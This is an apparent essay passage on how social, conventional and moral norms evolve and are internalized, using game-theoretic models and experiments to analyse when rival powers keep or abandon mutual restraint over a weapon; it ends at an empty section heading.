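In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, the economist Herbert Gintis (2003) asked how people could have evolved the capacity to feel guilt and shame at breaking a norm, since those who obeyed norms only when doing so benefited them would seem to do better. He argued that people pursue what evolution has made them want, rather than reproductive success itself. Human culture changed faster than those wants could adapt, so people who could learn new wants from their society had an advantage.

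In Gintis's model, a variant of one gene gives people the ability to internalize norms but slightly reduces their reproductive success. Children with this variant can learn norms from their parents. Some who don't learn a norm at home learn it from the wider society, through schools, rituals or the threat of ostracism. The ability is worth having because some norms, such as those of hygiene or hard work, benefit the person who holds them. Norms that disadvantage the holder but help the group can then spread in the same way. People can't easily keep only the norms that benefit them, because it isn't obvious which ones do, and nobody can question more than a small fraction of what they have been taught.

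People also imitate those who do better than they do, and this can destroy a costly norm. Let c be the share of reproductive success that the norm costs. Let g be the strength of socialization outside the family, and i the strength of the tendency to switch to better-rewarded behaviour. A population in which everyone holds the costly norm is stable if

i < (g − c) / (1 − g).

With g at 0.3 and c at 0.05, the norm survives as long as i is below about 0.36. If c rises to 0.2, the limit falls to about 0.14. A norm that requires more sacrifice can therefore survive only if people copy success more slowly or society teaches the norm more intensively.

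Gintis also simulated 256 competing groups, each starting with 100 members and its own norm, which could help or harm the group. At the start, about 10 per cent of people held their group's norm. By the end more than 85 per cent did, and no group with a harmful norm had survived. The average strength of imitation had fallen from 25 to 9 per cent, because copying success helped individuals but weakened their groups. Gintis thinks the easiest norms to internalize are those that resemble self-interest. Telling the truth usually pays, so it easily becomes a matter of right and wrong. A policy of restraint that has served a country well for decades might become a moral rule in the same way.

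Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, modeled groups whose members decide whether to contribute to a joint effort and whether to punish free riders. Each person weighs material payoffs against the norm, but at first gives the norm no weight. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, reran and extended the model. In their version, groups of 16 interact for 40 rounds in each generation, and people adjust to what the others did in the previous round. Groups with more cooperation are more likely to reproduce, but within each group the people with the highest payoffs leave the most offspring. Half of each group then moves elsewhere. The researchers fix the content of the norm, so only people's readiness to internalize it evolves.

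In Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations, internalization evolved under a wide range of conditions, and cooperation eventually became "instinctive". Internalization evolved much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders, while promoting participation alone was not effective. Most people usually ended up with an intermediate level of internalization, though some runs produced a few who would make any sacrifice for the group or who ignored norms altogether.

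Kido and Takezawa found that praising cooperation too strongly could backfire. When the norm's value was 1 for cooperation and 0.5 for punishment, only about 3 per cent of people cooperated on average. They suggest that free riders exploited those who had internalized the duty to cooperate. Where cooperation succeeded, some members had strongly internalized a duty to punish, and selfish members cooperated to avoid punishment.

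These results do not transfer easily to two rival powers, which have no large group around them to punish violations. The models also reward cooperation within a group, and competition between groups drives the process. They can explain why citizens and officials absorb the norms of their own society, but not why those norms would call for restraint towards another society. Such restraint would have to come from what the society happens to teach, for instance about killing civilians.

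Teaching a rule does not always produce a moral norm, either. *How we learn social norms* (2023) suggests that people may store a new norm as part of their own values, as a memory of what the majority does, or as a default for uncertain situations. Only the first is a moral norm in the sense used here. An official who avoids a weapon because similar countries avoid it may change his mind if those countries start using it.

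People can also change their convictions to fit their conduct. Gavrilets and colleagues describe a model by Matthew Rabin in which people choose both what to do and what to regard as acceptable. Greater discomfort about immoral acts can then lead people to revise their beliefs instead of their behaviour, and so to behave worse. Gavrilets (2021) predicts in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* that, in the long run, a group's average behaviour and attitudes depend largely on a balance between material payoffs and the values that authorities promote. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (2025) models a prisoner's dilemma in which beliefs and preferences about norms evolve. Many different kinds of society were stable in that model, which suggests that history may matter too.

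### If morality grew out of convention

Some game theorists doubt that moral norms are fundamentally different from conventions. Brian Skyrms and the economist Ken Binmore see moral rules as patterns of behaviour that solved games people played repeatedly and spread because people copied what worked. Verbeek is more cautious but thinks Lewis's analysis fits at least some moral norms. Sugden's rule of good standing, for example, has much the same content as a duty of mutual aid. People can also follow it because it is the established rule, much as a moral person does his duty because it is his duty.

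One of Kido and Takezawa's simulations shows how a convention might turn into a moral norm. They assumed that people already had some tendency to copy the majority, which had evolved for other purposes. Cooperation first spread through conformity, then fell to about 50 per cent, and recovered as people internalized the norm and began to punish violators. By about the 2,500th generation, the tendency to conform had almost disappeared. The simulation isn't evidence that this happened, but it shows that the sceptics' account and internalization are compatible.

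The main objection to treating morality as convention is that conventions could have been different, whereas a rule against murder has no obvious alternative. Verbeek replies that not every alternative is a serious one. We could have had a 26-syllable word for "cat", but it would have been a worse convention. Even the rule against murder has parts that vary, such as who counts as innocent and whether rulers are exempt. Similarly, people who agree that it is wrong to kill civilians in war may still need a convention about which targets are civilian.

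Verbeek rejects a possible defense of Lewis, that morality itself makes some outcomes stand out. On this defense, people converge on not killing because everyone can see that nobody is harmed if nobody kills. Verbeek argues that if the absence of harm already gives each person a reason not to kill, the rule does not depend on expectations and is not a convention. If it gives them no reason, nothing justifies their expecting one another to choose that outcome, and the rule is an accident after all. Verbeek therefore asks separately why a community should have a certain rule and why its members should comply once it exists. Lewis's theory can answer only the second question. Applied to rivals, it explains restraint only while each side still expects the other to show it.

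There may also be a limit to how much of morality can be convention. In *Normativity in Lewis' and Bicchieri's Accounts of Conventions and Norms*, Valković (2018) argues, as Lewis does, that the moral force of conventions comes from independent principles. If those principles were conventions too, their moral force would have to come from further principles, and so on without end. Skyrms and Binmore can reply that they are explaining how people came to behave as they do, not justifying it.

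The Grounds View separates moral from conventional judgements by the reasons people would give for them now, so the distinction holds even if sceptics are right about where morality came from. Edmundson notes that Southwood leaves open the possibility that all moral judgements are conventional at bottom and that people mistakenly project them onto the world. The calculation with m doesn't depend on where the norm came from either. When T is 5, a power with a moral cost of 2.5 will restrain itself even if it expects its rival to proceed, whether its conviction came from religion, philosophy or a forgotten bargain.

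The sceptics' account matters more for how long a conviction is likely to last. If a moral rule spread only because it solved a recurring game, it may lose support once the game changes. People will copy those who do better by ignoring it, and parents and schools may stop teaching it. This decline would probably take years or generations, whereas a government can lose confidence in its rival's restraint in a day.

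## Social norms, and how to tell which kind of norm is at work

The Ik, a starving people of hunters and gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972, had rules about sharing food and returning favours, but went to great lengths to avoid situations where the rules applied. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return. They hunted alone and in secret because they would have had to share their catch with anyone they met on the way. People who thought sharing was right whatever others did would have shared, and people who cared nothing for the rule could have hunted openly and refused to share. *The Rules We Live By* uses the case to show that a norm can affect what people do even when nobody can be seen obeying it. The Ik's rules were social norms, which depend on expectations, as conventions do, but can also require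 people to give up something they would rather keep, as moral norms can.

### Conditional preferences

Bicchieri identifies two beliefs behind a social norm. Empirical expectations are beliefs that enough others follow the rule, and normative expectations are beliefs that enough others expect one to follow it. The norm exists if enough members of a group know the rule and would prefer to follow it if they held both beliefs. Bicchieri intends the definition for situations where people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating.

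Some people comply only if they also believe that others want them to and may reward or punish them. Other people comply without the prospect of reward or punishment because they find the expectation reasonable.

The number of others that counts as "enough" varies from person to person. Two governments could accept the same rule, but one might abandon it after a single foreign breach while the other tolerated several. Under this definition, a norm can also exist while nobody follows it. Rivals who are all building a weapon may still share a norm against building it if each would rather stop once it expected the others to stop.

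The expectations can be mistaken too. Bicchieri describes a society in which many women dislike wearing a veil, but each takes the others' veils as a sign of deep religious conviction and so wears her own. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri suspects that norms about private conduct may last a long time because nobody sees the breaches, and then decay quickly once people learn how common breaches are.

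### What a social norm adds to the payoffs

Bicchieri also expresses the idea as a utility function, a formula for how much a person values each outcome. It takes the person's material payoff and subtracts a penalty whenever someone breaks the norm. The penalty is the largest loss that the breach causes to anyone other than the offender, multiplied by k, the person's sensitivity to the norm.

Suppose the norm tells each of the two powers to restrain if the other does. If both proceed, neither has broken it. If only one proceeds, the other gets S instead of R, so each power's payoff falls by k(R − S). With T at 5 and the other payoffs as before, that loss is 4k. If k is 0.5 for both powers, the payoffs become:

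| | B restrains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| **A proceeds** | 3, −2 | 2, 2 |

Restraining is now the best response to restraint (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), so the norm has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as a moderate moral cost did. This happens whenever k is above (T − R)/(R − S), which is 1/4 here.

The penalty also falls on the victim, because in this model people dislike suffering a breach as well as committing one. Restraining alone is now worth −2 instead of 0, and the belief threshold is high:

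p* = (2 + 4k) / (1 + 8k).

When k is 0.5, a power must be 80 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. That threshold drops to 67 per cent when k is 1, but it never falls below 50 per cent, no matter how large k becomes. (Bicchieri gives a threshold of 1/2 for a similar example with k at 2, but the payoffs there make it 5/7.) So however much a power cares about the social norm, it will still proceed if it thinks its rival will probably proceed. A moral cost above 2, by contrast, made restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.

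### Seeing others and being seen

The political theorist Jon Elster divides norms by what triggers them. Moral norms, such as a duty to help people in distress, are unconditional. Quasi-moral norms apply when a person can see what others are doing. Someone who saves water in a drought because the neighbours are saving it, and would do so even if a high fence hid their own lawn, is following a quasi-moral norm. Social norms, in Elster's narrower sense, apply when other people can see what the person is doing. Someone who saves water only to avoid the neighbours' disapproval might still water the lawn at night.

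Bicchieri's broader term covers much of both kinds of norm. People who comply because they find others' expectations legitimate behave like Elster's quasi-moral householder, while those who need the threat of sanctions to comply behave like the householder who waters at night. The distinctions lead to different predictions about what a power will decide about a weapon.

| | If it learns that its rival is proceeding | If its own breach would go unseen |
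|---|---|---|
| **Convention** | Proceeds | Restrains if T is below R, but not if only retaliation deters it |
| **Quasi-moral norm** | Proceeds | Restrains |
| **Social norm in Elster's sense** | Depends on what observers would condemn | Proceeds |
| **Moral norm** | Restrains | Restrains |

A quasi-moral norm and a convention with T below R have the same entries in both columns, so only a change in payoffs or evidence about people's reasons can distinguish them.

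Elster argued in 1989 that guilt supports compliance with norms even when nobody is watching. Bicchieri disagrees, using the example of a man who has been lied to so often that he expects only lies, and who is then told that people expect him to be truthful. He would probably think the demand illegitimate and feel no guilt about lying. If so, guilt depends on accepting what others expect and cannot replace that acceptance. Bicchieri's reply works for people whose honesty was conditional to begin with, but somebody who thought lying wrong in itself could feel guilty even among liars.

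### Are social norms conventions?

Lewis held that every convention is also a norm, and some later theorists hold that at least some norms are conventions. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, reject both views. They use "norm" to mean a principle that a significant share of a group accepts. Like the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, they take acceptance to include a readiness to criticise people who violate the principle and to regard such criticism as fair.

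Their example of a convention without a norm is a group of friends who meet for lunch at Imelda's Inn every Friday at noon, each because the others will be there. They all had overbearing parents and hate obligations so much that they would stop enjoying the lunches if anyone felt bound to come, so a norm of attendance would end the convention.

For the reverse case, Southwood and Eriksson imagine that Moldovans generally think it wrong to urinate in public swimming pools, know that other Moldovans agree, and would be shocked to discover anyone doing it, but that many do it in secret. The norm exists, but there is no convention because there is no regularity of behaviour. The norm can still be social rather than moral if Moldovans justify it partly by a general practice of refraining, which they wrongly believe exists. Two rivals could likewise each condemn a weapon, believe that the other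 has none, and build it in secret.

This argument has little force against Bicchieri, whose definition also allows a norm to exist without being followed, but another of their arguments does count against her. Suppose all Australians accept that nobody should go naked on the beach, but each of them would rather go naked, even if everyone else stayed dressed and disapproved. Southwood and Eriksson say the norm still exists, whereas Bicchieri's definition implies that it doesn't, because nobody has the conditional preference it requires.

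The better definition depends on what one wants to explain. Preferences are a better guide to who will hold back, but acceptance of a principle is a better guide to who will conceal or deny a breach, or denounce someone else's. Southwood and Eriksson think the main function of norms is to make people accountable to one another, while conventions help people coordinate.

Lahno (2016) argues in *Norms as Equilibria* that theories that treat norms as equilibria can show which patterns of behaviour can last, but cannot explain why a norm motivates anyone. Even Bicchieri's "normative" expectations are beliefs about a fact, namely what other people expect or think one ought to do. A person may comply out of fear, habit, a wish to please or a sense of obligation, and the utility function represents all of these as the same change in payoffs. Lahno concludes that the account of obligation has to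 come from outside the theory.

The calculation of p* is still valid despite this criticism, since it uses only the numbers. But two powers with the same k today may behave very differently later. If k comes from fear of an alliance's disapproval, it will disappear when the alliance breaks up, whereas a k that comes from a sense of obligation may last.

In *What are social norms?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026) base norms on communication rather than attitudes or behaviour. They say a norm arises when enough members of a group have communicated to enough other members that they want some conduct to be obligatory. Someone at a neighbourhood meeting says that it has become good practice to keep the noise down after 10 pm, for example, and everybody nods and sees the others nodding. Communication can also be wordless, as when passengers on the London Underground tut at someone blocking the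 left side of an escalator.

Dietrich and Spiekermann defend this view by imagining a group whose members all dream, independently, that the others expect a certain behaviour. When they wake, they all believe the dream, come to expect the behaviour themselves and start doing it. This meets the conditions that many rival theories set for a norm, but Dietrich and Spiekermann deny that there is one, because nobody has communicated anything. They compare norms to contracts, which bind the parties because they signed, whatever they privately thought. Unlike a contract, a norm fades unless people renew it from time to time.

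The same approach explains how a convention can turn into a norm. People on a crowded staircase begin to keep left because it prevents collisions, and they push past anyone in the way. At first the push is only aggressive, but once the practice is familiar, others take the same push as a reproach, and keeping left has become an obligation.

If this is right, what governments say after a breach matters a good deal, because even insincere protests renew the norm, while silence lets it fade. But the account is an incomplete guide to future restraint. The dreamers would behave just like people with a real norm until something tested them, and what they did then would depend on their attitudes.

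### Changing what people expect

A long record of restraint is equally consistent with a social norm, a convention, or a moral norm. Researchers can distinguish the three by changing the payoffs, or by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing what people expect, who is watching, or what the rules permit.

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, used the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to share with another, who has no say. Before the dictators chose, the researchers shifted their expectations, towards selfishness or fairness, about what other dictators do and what other dictators think one ought to do. When the two expectations conflicted, Bicchieri and Xiao found that beliefs about what others do significantly predicted a dictator's choice. Beliefs about what others think one ought to do had no significant effect once the researchers accounted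 for beliefs about what others do.

The dictator game suits this test because no dictator's earnings depend on what other dictators do. A person who shares less because others are selfish cannot be doing so to protect her earnings, so her willingness to share must have depended on what others do. Someone who shares just as much after learning that most people keep everything is probably following a moral norm, at least at those stakes.

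The test is harder to apply to rivals. A state that starts building a weapon when it learns that its rival is building one may have had only a conditional commitment, or it may have had a moral conviction too weak to outweigh the danger of holding back alone. Its reaction to a breach by a state that poses no threat to it would be better evidence, because self-defence could not explain any weakening of its support for the rule.

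In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri suggests another experiment to distinguish people who follow a norm from people who are simply benevolent. The experimenter tells the subject that the other player will move next and must do the opposite of whatever she does, so she can only exploit or be exploited. The same experiment would reveal strong moral conviction. With T at 5, a power with Bicchieri's utility function values proceeding alone at 5 − 4k and restraining alone at −4k. The difference is 5 for any k, so even a power that is very sensitive to the social norm will proceed, while a power with a moral cost above 5 will restrain.

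### Removing the audience

In dictator games, many people divide the money exactly in half rather than giving slightly less. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) note that dictators become more selfish when they are more anonymous or when the procedure obscures their part in the outcome. Some of what looks like fairness therefore depends on having an audience. The sharing that remains under anonymity could come from moral or quasi-moral norms.

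Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, asked people about their norms directly and then observed their behavior. In an online survey, participants rated every possible action in four games, including the dictator game, on a six-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. They rated each action once according to their own opinion and once according to society's. For the ratings of society's opinion, they earned €0.30 each time their answer matched the most common one. About four weeks later, 250 of them played the games for money in a laboratory.

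The two sets of ratings were closely correlated (0.65 to 0.76) but differed in about half of all cases. The researchers then estimated how much weight people gave to money, to society's opinion and to their own. Among the 127 people who chose in private, the weights across all four games were 0.443 for each euro, 0.514 for each point of social approval and 0.933 for each point of personal approval. Dividing by the weight on money gives a value of about €1.20 for a point of social approval and about €2.10 for a point of personal approval. The ratings ran from −1 to 1, so people who found one action fully appropriate and another fully inappropriate would, on average, have given up about €4.20 to avoid acting against their own opinion. This comes close to measuring the moral cost m, though only for stakes of around €10.

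The other 123 participants learned at the start that they would later have to stand up, give their first names and read their choices aloud. In the estimate that combined both groups, the weight on social norms rose from 0.371 to 1.119, while the weight on personal norms hardly changed. A point of social approval was worth about €3 to participants, up from about €1. The increase was clear in the two versions of the dictator game but not in the two games about rejecting unfair offers and punishing unfair people.

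Participants might have wanted to impress the experimenters, so Bašić and Verrina ran a further experiment in which even the experimenters could not link choices to people. The results held. They also held among participants who said they did not remember the survey perfectly. In *Personal norms in the online public good game*, Catola and colleagues (2021) likewise found that people's own norms predicted their contributions to a common fund better than social norms did. They asked about norms after people had played, however, so participants could have chosen answers that justified what they had just done. The researchers ran an additional experiment to check for this.

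A personal norm in these experiments is not quite a moral norm in the sense used here, because it can depend on what others do. The survey asked for people's own opinions, independent of what others thought, but someone may sincerely believe that she ought to share only if most people do. To distinguish her from someone who would share anyway, an experiment must also change what she expects others to do.

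### Lifting the rule

Another method is to ask people whether an act would still be wrong if the rule against it were lifted. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and colleagues asked children, for example, whether it would be all right to hit another child, or to talk without raising their hand, if the teacher allowed it. Even young children tended to say that hitting would still be wrong but talking out of turn would be fine. Many psychologists concluded that people see harmful acts as wrong whatever the authorities say, and breaches of convention as wrong only while the rule exists.

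In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues tested adults with examples from outside the schoolyard. People were more willing to accept an officer whipping a sailor on a ship three centuries ago than on a modern one. They were also more willing to accept the physical abuse of military trainees when the authorities allowed it than when they had forbidden it. Because people's judgements of these seriously harmful acts varied with the period or the orders in force, Turiel's questions don't divide cases cleanly into moral and conventional ones.

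An order can change the reasons for an act as well as its legality. Somebody may believe that harsh training saves lives in battle and that the authorities know best when it does. That person's judgement has moral grounds but still depends on what the authorities permit. Similarly, an official who says that a weapon would become acceptable if the treaty banning it lapsed may think that only the treaty made the weapon wrong, or may take the lapse as evidence that the weapon is less harmful than people feared. Asking why the treaty matters would be more informative than asking only whether the weapon would become acceptable.

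### When the party is a government

Nobody can randomly assign different expectations to government cabinets or ask them to read their choices aloud, so historians and political scientists have to look for occasions when something similar happened by chance.

Records of private deliberations are most useful when news arrived partway through. If officials learned from intelligence that a rival had secretly broken a limit, comparing the minutes from before and after is a rough version of the test that changes expectations. Officials who had argued for restraint may now say it is pointless, or they may accept that the danger has grown and still oppose the weapon for the same reasons as before.

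People are sometimes wrong about their own reasons, though. Bicchieri cites experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people became less likely to help someone in distress as the number of bystanders rose, without realising that the bystanders had affected them. When asked, people tend to give whatever explanation seems plausible. Ministers presumably do the same, so what changes their position is better evidence of their reasons than the explanation they give.

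Silence in the minutes is also hard to interpret. Bicchieri stresses that people often follow norms automatically and notice them only when someone breaks them. So the strongest prohibition might leave no trace, because no one thought of proposing the act. But an option can be missing for other reasons. Nicholson's memorandum on the Seistan railway left out mutual restraint, and nothing suggests that he objected to it on moral grounds.

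A document's intended readers also affect how convincing its stated reasons are. In Bašić and Verrina's experiment, participants' knowing in advance that others would hear their choices was enough to influence them. Moral reasons in a diary, or in a note to one trusted colleague, are therefore more convincing than the same reasons in a speech or a memoir, which can overstate conviction. But private records can understate it, because a closed meeting also has an audience, and officials who want to seem hard-headed may present a moral objection as a worry about allies or public opinion.

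The most direct evidence of an internalized moral norm would be a government that could have broken the limit, expected to gain by it, believed that nobody would find out, and still held back. Fear of retaliation or condemnation could not explain such restraint. If the government also believed that its rival was cheating, a quasi-moral norm could not explain it either. Such cases are hard to find, because governments rarely feel certain that a breach will stay secret, and a decision not to act produces fewer records than a programme does. Successful secret breaches are also missing from the record, so the archives probably make restraint look more common than it was.

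Members of a government may also hold back for different reasons. If most ministers fear exposure and one thinks the act is wrong, the cabinet will restrain itself while others are watching. Once a breach could stay hidden, the decision may depend on whether that minister can block it.

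## What changed payoffs do to conventions

A convention of restraint holds only if each power is confident enough that the other will show restraint, and the confidence needed depends on the payoffs. In the original table, with T at 3, the belief threshold p* is 2/3. If T rises to 3.5, a power loses only 0.5 instead of 1 by proceeding against a rival that shows restraint, and p* rises to 0.8. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, and two powers that are sure of each other will still show restraint. But if each is only 75 per cent sure of the other, both will now proceed.

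Once T, the payoff for defecting while the other side cooperates, exceeds R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, even complete confidence that the other side will cooperate is not enough to sustain restraint in a single encounter. Restraint then depends on δ, the weight each side gives to the next round.

### Why restraint can fail without warning

Suppose each power thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will hold back. As T rises from 3 to 3.7, the threshold p* rises from 67 to 87 per cent, and both powers still hold back. At T = 3.8 the threshold is 91 per cent, and both proceed. Until then, an observer could infer from their restraint that their confidence was above the threshold, but not by how much.

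If the two are not equally confident, restraint ends when the less confident one reaches its limit. Say A is 95 per cent confident and B is 85 per cent confident. B reaches its limit when T is about 3.65, and A would reach its own at about 3.9. But if A understands B's position, it expects B to proceed at 3.65, and its own confidence collapses at the same moment.

The same thing can happen among many parties. Suppose one of ten states is about to break a limit. A second will follow if one state has broken it, a third if two have, and so on, so a single breach ends restraint in all ten. If the second state instead waits for two breaches, the first breach stays isolated. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied thresholds like these in 1978. They make collapse hard to predict, because two groups with almost identical members can behave in opposite ways.

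The convention doesn't recover when the original payoffs return. If T falls back to 3, mutual proceeding is still an equilibrium, and each power needs to be 67 per cent confident that its rival, which has just been proceeding, will hold back.

### When only the future supports restraint

When T increases from 5 to 7, the minimum δ for restraint in the repeated game rises from 1/3 to 3/5. The last two columns show how confident a power must be that its rival is following the trigger strategy.

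| T | Minimum δ | p* if δ is 0.6 | p* if δ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| **6** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| **7** | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Powers that expect a long future are barely affected by the rise in temptation, because the extra 2 they could gain once is small beside what they would lose in later rounds. Powers with a δ of 0.6 used to need even odds that the other would restrain, and now they need certainty. If the temptation payoff rises above 8, the two could also do better by taking turns at proceeding, for an average of more than 4 each, than by restraining together.

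### Which convention survives mistakes

One way to predict whether players will restrain or proceed when both are equilibria is risk dominance, a concept that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988. In a game like the stag hunt, an equilibrium is risk dominant if each side's part in it is the best response to a rival that is equally likely to restrain or proceed. Restraint is risk dominant when p* is below 1/2. In the original table, restraint is not risk dominant even before the payoff shift, and would be only if T were below 2. In the repeated game, restraint is risk dominant only if δ is above 3/5 when T is 5, or above 5/7 when T is 7. In both cases, this is a higher δ than restraint needs to be an equilibrium.

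In 1993 the economist Peyton Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, studied what happens when people occasionally make mistakes. Suppose 28 states meet in random pairs each round. Each normally makes its best response to what the whole group did in the previous round, but has a 1 per cent chance of doing the opposite by mistake. When everyone restrains and T is 3, restraint collapses only if at least 10 states make a mistake in the same round, which takes the share restraining below 2/3. When everyone proceeds, restraint returns only if at least 19 states make a mistake in the same round. As mistakes become rarer, the chance of 19 at once falls much faster than the chance of 10 at once, so in the very long run the group spends nearly all its time proceeding. Economists call such an outcome stochastically stable, and in games like this one it is also the risk-dominant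 outcome.

A higher temptation reduces the number of mistakes that restraint can absorb.

| T | Mistakes in one round that end restraint | Average wait for that many |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 10 | About 9 trillion rounds |
| **3.5** | 6 | About 3 million rounds |
| **3.8** | 3 | About 370 rounds |

The long-run prediction is therefore no use when T is 3, because it would take too long for anyone to see it come true, but it matters when T is 3.8. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. In practice, a false report that reaches every capital on the same day could cause ten mistakes as easily as one.

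Two rivals have no wider group to soften the effect of a mistake, but each can judge the other by a long record of encounters. If that record covers their last 28 encounters, a power can overlook nine breaches when T is 3 but only two when T is 3.8.

Theoretical results for repeated dilemmas are mixed. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, mention a result by Oscar Volij in which simple automata play the game and always defecting is the only stochastically stable strategy. In a gift-giving game that other economists studied, cooperation is stochastically stable, but only if it pays more than the minimum needed for it to be an equilibrium.

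### Groups that kept an outdated norm

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, created a norm in the laboratory and then made it obsolete. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most with 20 members. In every round, members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger for a person whose colour was rare in the society. In the societies where the researchers varied the benefit and the penalty, everyone soon settled on blue. Then, at random times, members began to earn more from green, until green was better for everyone, as they had known in advance it would be.

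By the end everyone would have gained if the whole society had moved to green, but anyone who moved early paid for it. The researchers worked out a tipping threshold, the share of people who must have left blue before leaving pays even for someone who doesn't expect to influence anyone:

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (benefit of green / maximum penalty).

None of six societies changed when the tipping threshold was 43 per cent. All six changed when a larger benefit lowered it to 30 per cent, and five of six did when a smaller penalty lowered it to 23 per cent. These thresholds correspond to p* values of 57, 70 and 77 per cent, since blue is the better choice as long as more than that share of people stay with it. So raising p* had no visible effect up to some point, beyond which nearly every society switched.

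Someone still had to go first, and in the model a person will do so if she thinks her example will bring the change forward by enough rounds. She must expect to speed it up by about six rounds when the threshold is 43 per cent, but by only one and a half when it is 30 per cent. With the spread of expectations that Andreoni and colleagues estimated, about one person in a hundred would go first at the higher threshold and more than half would at the lower one. The people who did go first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conforming. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

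In six further societies, members set the penalties themselves. They could have made change easy by keeping them low, but they raised them over time, and only one society changed. People who had just paid a large penalty were particularly likely to vote for higher ones. Gavrilets and colleagues give a similar reason for the persistence of unprofitable behaviour, among others: people enforce norms they privately dislike.

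With the threshold back at 43 per cent, five of six societies changed when the researchers let members say in a poll which colour they preferred. Only one of six changed when members got instant feedback on one another's choices. The feedback discouraged people from trying, probably because it showed them how many were still choosing blue. A convention that payoffs no longer favour can therefore collapse after an event that changes no payoffs, if the event reveals that most parties want to leave.

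Armed rivals have less protection than these societies did. In the experiment, the pioneer bore most of the loss from a mismatch. But in the stag hunt with T at 3.9, a power that proceeds alone loses only 0.1, while the rival it leaves behind loses 4.

Norms can also erode slowly. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, ran an online game with 286 people, one round a day for 28 days. Each day, participants joined new groups of six and received 100 points each. Unless a group gave up 300 points in total, its members risked losing whatever they had kept. One set of participants faced a 90 per cent risk for two weeks and then a 60 per cent risk.

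Each group of six needed an average contribution of 50 points to reach its target. If the other five gave 50 each, the sixth did best to give 50 too and keep 50 for certain. Giving nothing was worth 10 on average at the higher risk and 40 at the lower, so equal sharing remained an equilibrium when the risk fell, but giving nothing became more tempting. On the day the risk fell, average contributions dropped from 51.9 to 49.3, still more than the 46.7 that people who had known only the lower risk were giving after two weeks. Contributions then declined by about a third of a point a day. When the risk rose instead, people increased their contributions at once and kept them at the new level. Small differences in giving had large effects because average contributions were so close to the 50 needed. Groups succeeded 75 per cent of the time at the higher risk and 48 per cent at the lower.

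### What recent models add

De, Nau and Gelfand (2017), in *Understanding Norm Change*, give an exact condition for an old norm to survive competition from a better one. Let the old norm pay a and the new one b, and let c, between 0 and 1, measure how far people's payoffs depend on doing the same as others. The old norm remains an equilibrium if

c ≥ (b − a)/b.

For the old norm to survive, c must be at least 1/3 if the new norm pays 50 per cent more, and at least 1/2 if it pays twice as much. When c is 1/2 and the new norm pays 50 per cent more, the old norm lasts only while more than 80 per cent of people follow it. The need to coordinate can therefore protect a norm from a large payoff shift, but a fairly small group of defectors can still overturn it.

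How quickly a population changes norms depends on how conformist it is. In the model in *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures* (De, Nau and colleagues, 2018), more conformist populations are slower to start moving to a norm with higher payoffs. If the pressure to conform switches abruptly to the new norm once it has a majority, they then complete the change faster than less conformist populations. This speedup does not occur if the pressure shifts gradually.

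Whether a norm spreads also depends on who is in contact with whom. Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues (2026), in *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, simulated people who sometimes copied their neighbours in a network and sometimes acted strategically. When conformism was weak, a norm that required little sacrifice could spread through single contacts. In a conformist population, people adopted a norm that required a large sacrifice only after several neighbours had. Even an advantageous norm could fail to spread if its first adopters had too few connections with one another. For similar reasons, other states may not imitate a breach of restraint by an isolated state, but the same breach may spread if a few closely connected states commit it.

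### A habit that resisted temptation

In all these cases the old norm was still an equilibrium after the payoffs changed. *How history and convention create norms* (Guala and Mittone, 2010) reports experiments on what happens when it isn't. Groups of three anonymous students chose between a red and a blue button for ten rounds, and each earned 10 tokens whenever all three matched. Most groups soon settled on one colour. Before the tenth round, one member learned that matching again would earn all three members 200 tokens each, while switching would earn her 300 and the others nothing. The others did not know about the change, so she could count on them to repeat their choice. A token was worth three cents, so she would gain an extra €3 by switching.

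Only 29 per cent switched, compared with 68 per cent of participants who faced the same decision once, without the nine earlier rounds. Ordinary concern for others can explain why some people in both groups refused the money, but not why the earlier rounds made people so much less likely to switch.

The players do not seem to have been conforming to return a favour to partners who had cooperated with them. The results were the same when a computer made the other two players' moves in the final round, so that there was no intention to reward. Guala also doubts that they were just pressing the same button out of habit, partly because in a separate experiment by Guala and other colleagues, people conformed about as often in the last of four tempting rounds as in the first. Guala concludes that repetition gives conventions a normative force of their own, whatever produces it.

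It could also be loyalty to a group that had just earned money together, and nine rounds of shared success are unlike decades of mutual threat. Still, the experiment is relevant to the case where a technical advance tempts only one rival. Between selfish powers, such an advance ended restraint on both sides, because the untempted power foresaw the breach. If a history of restraint restrained the tempted power as reliably as it did these students, the other power could expect restraint with a probability of 71 per cent, just above the 2/3 it needs when its own T is 3. Without that history, the probability would be 32 per cent.

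### When small differences break coordination

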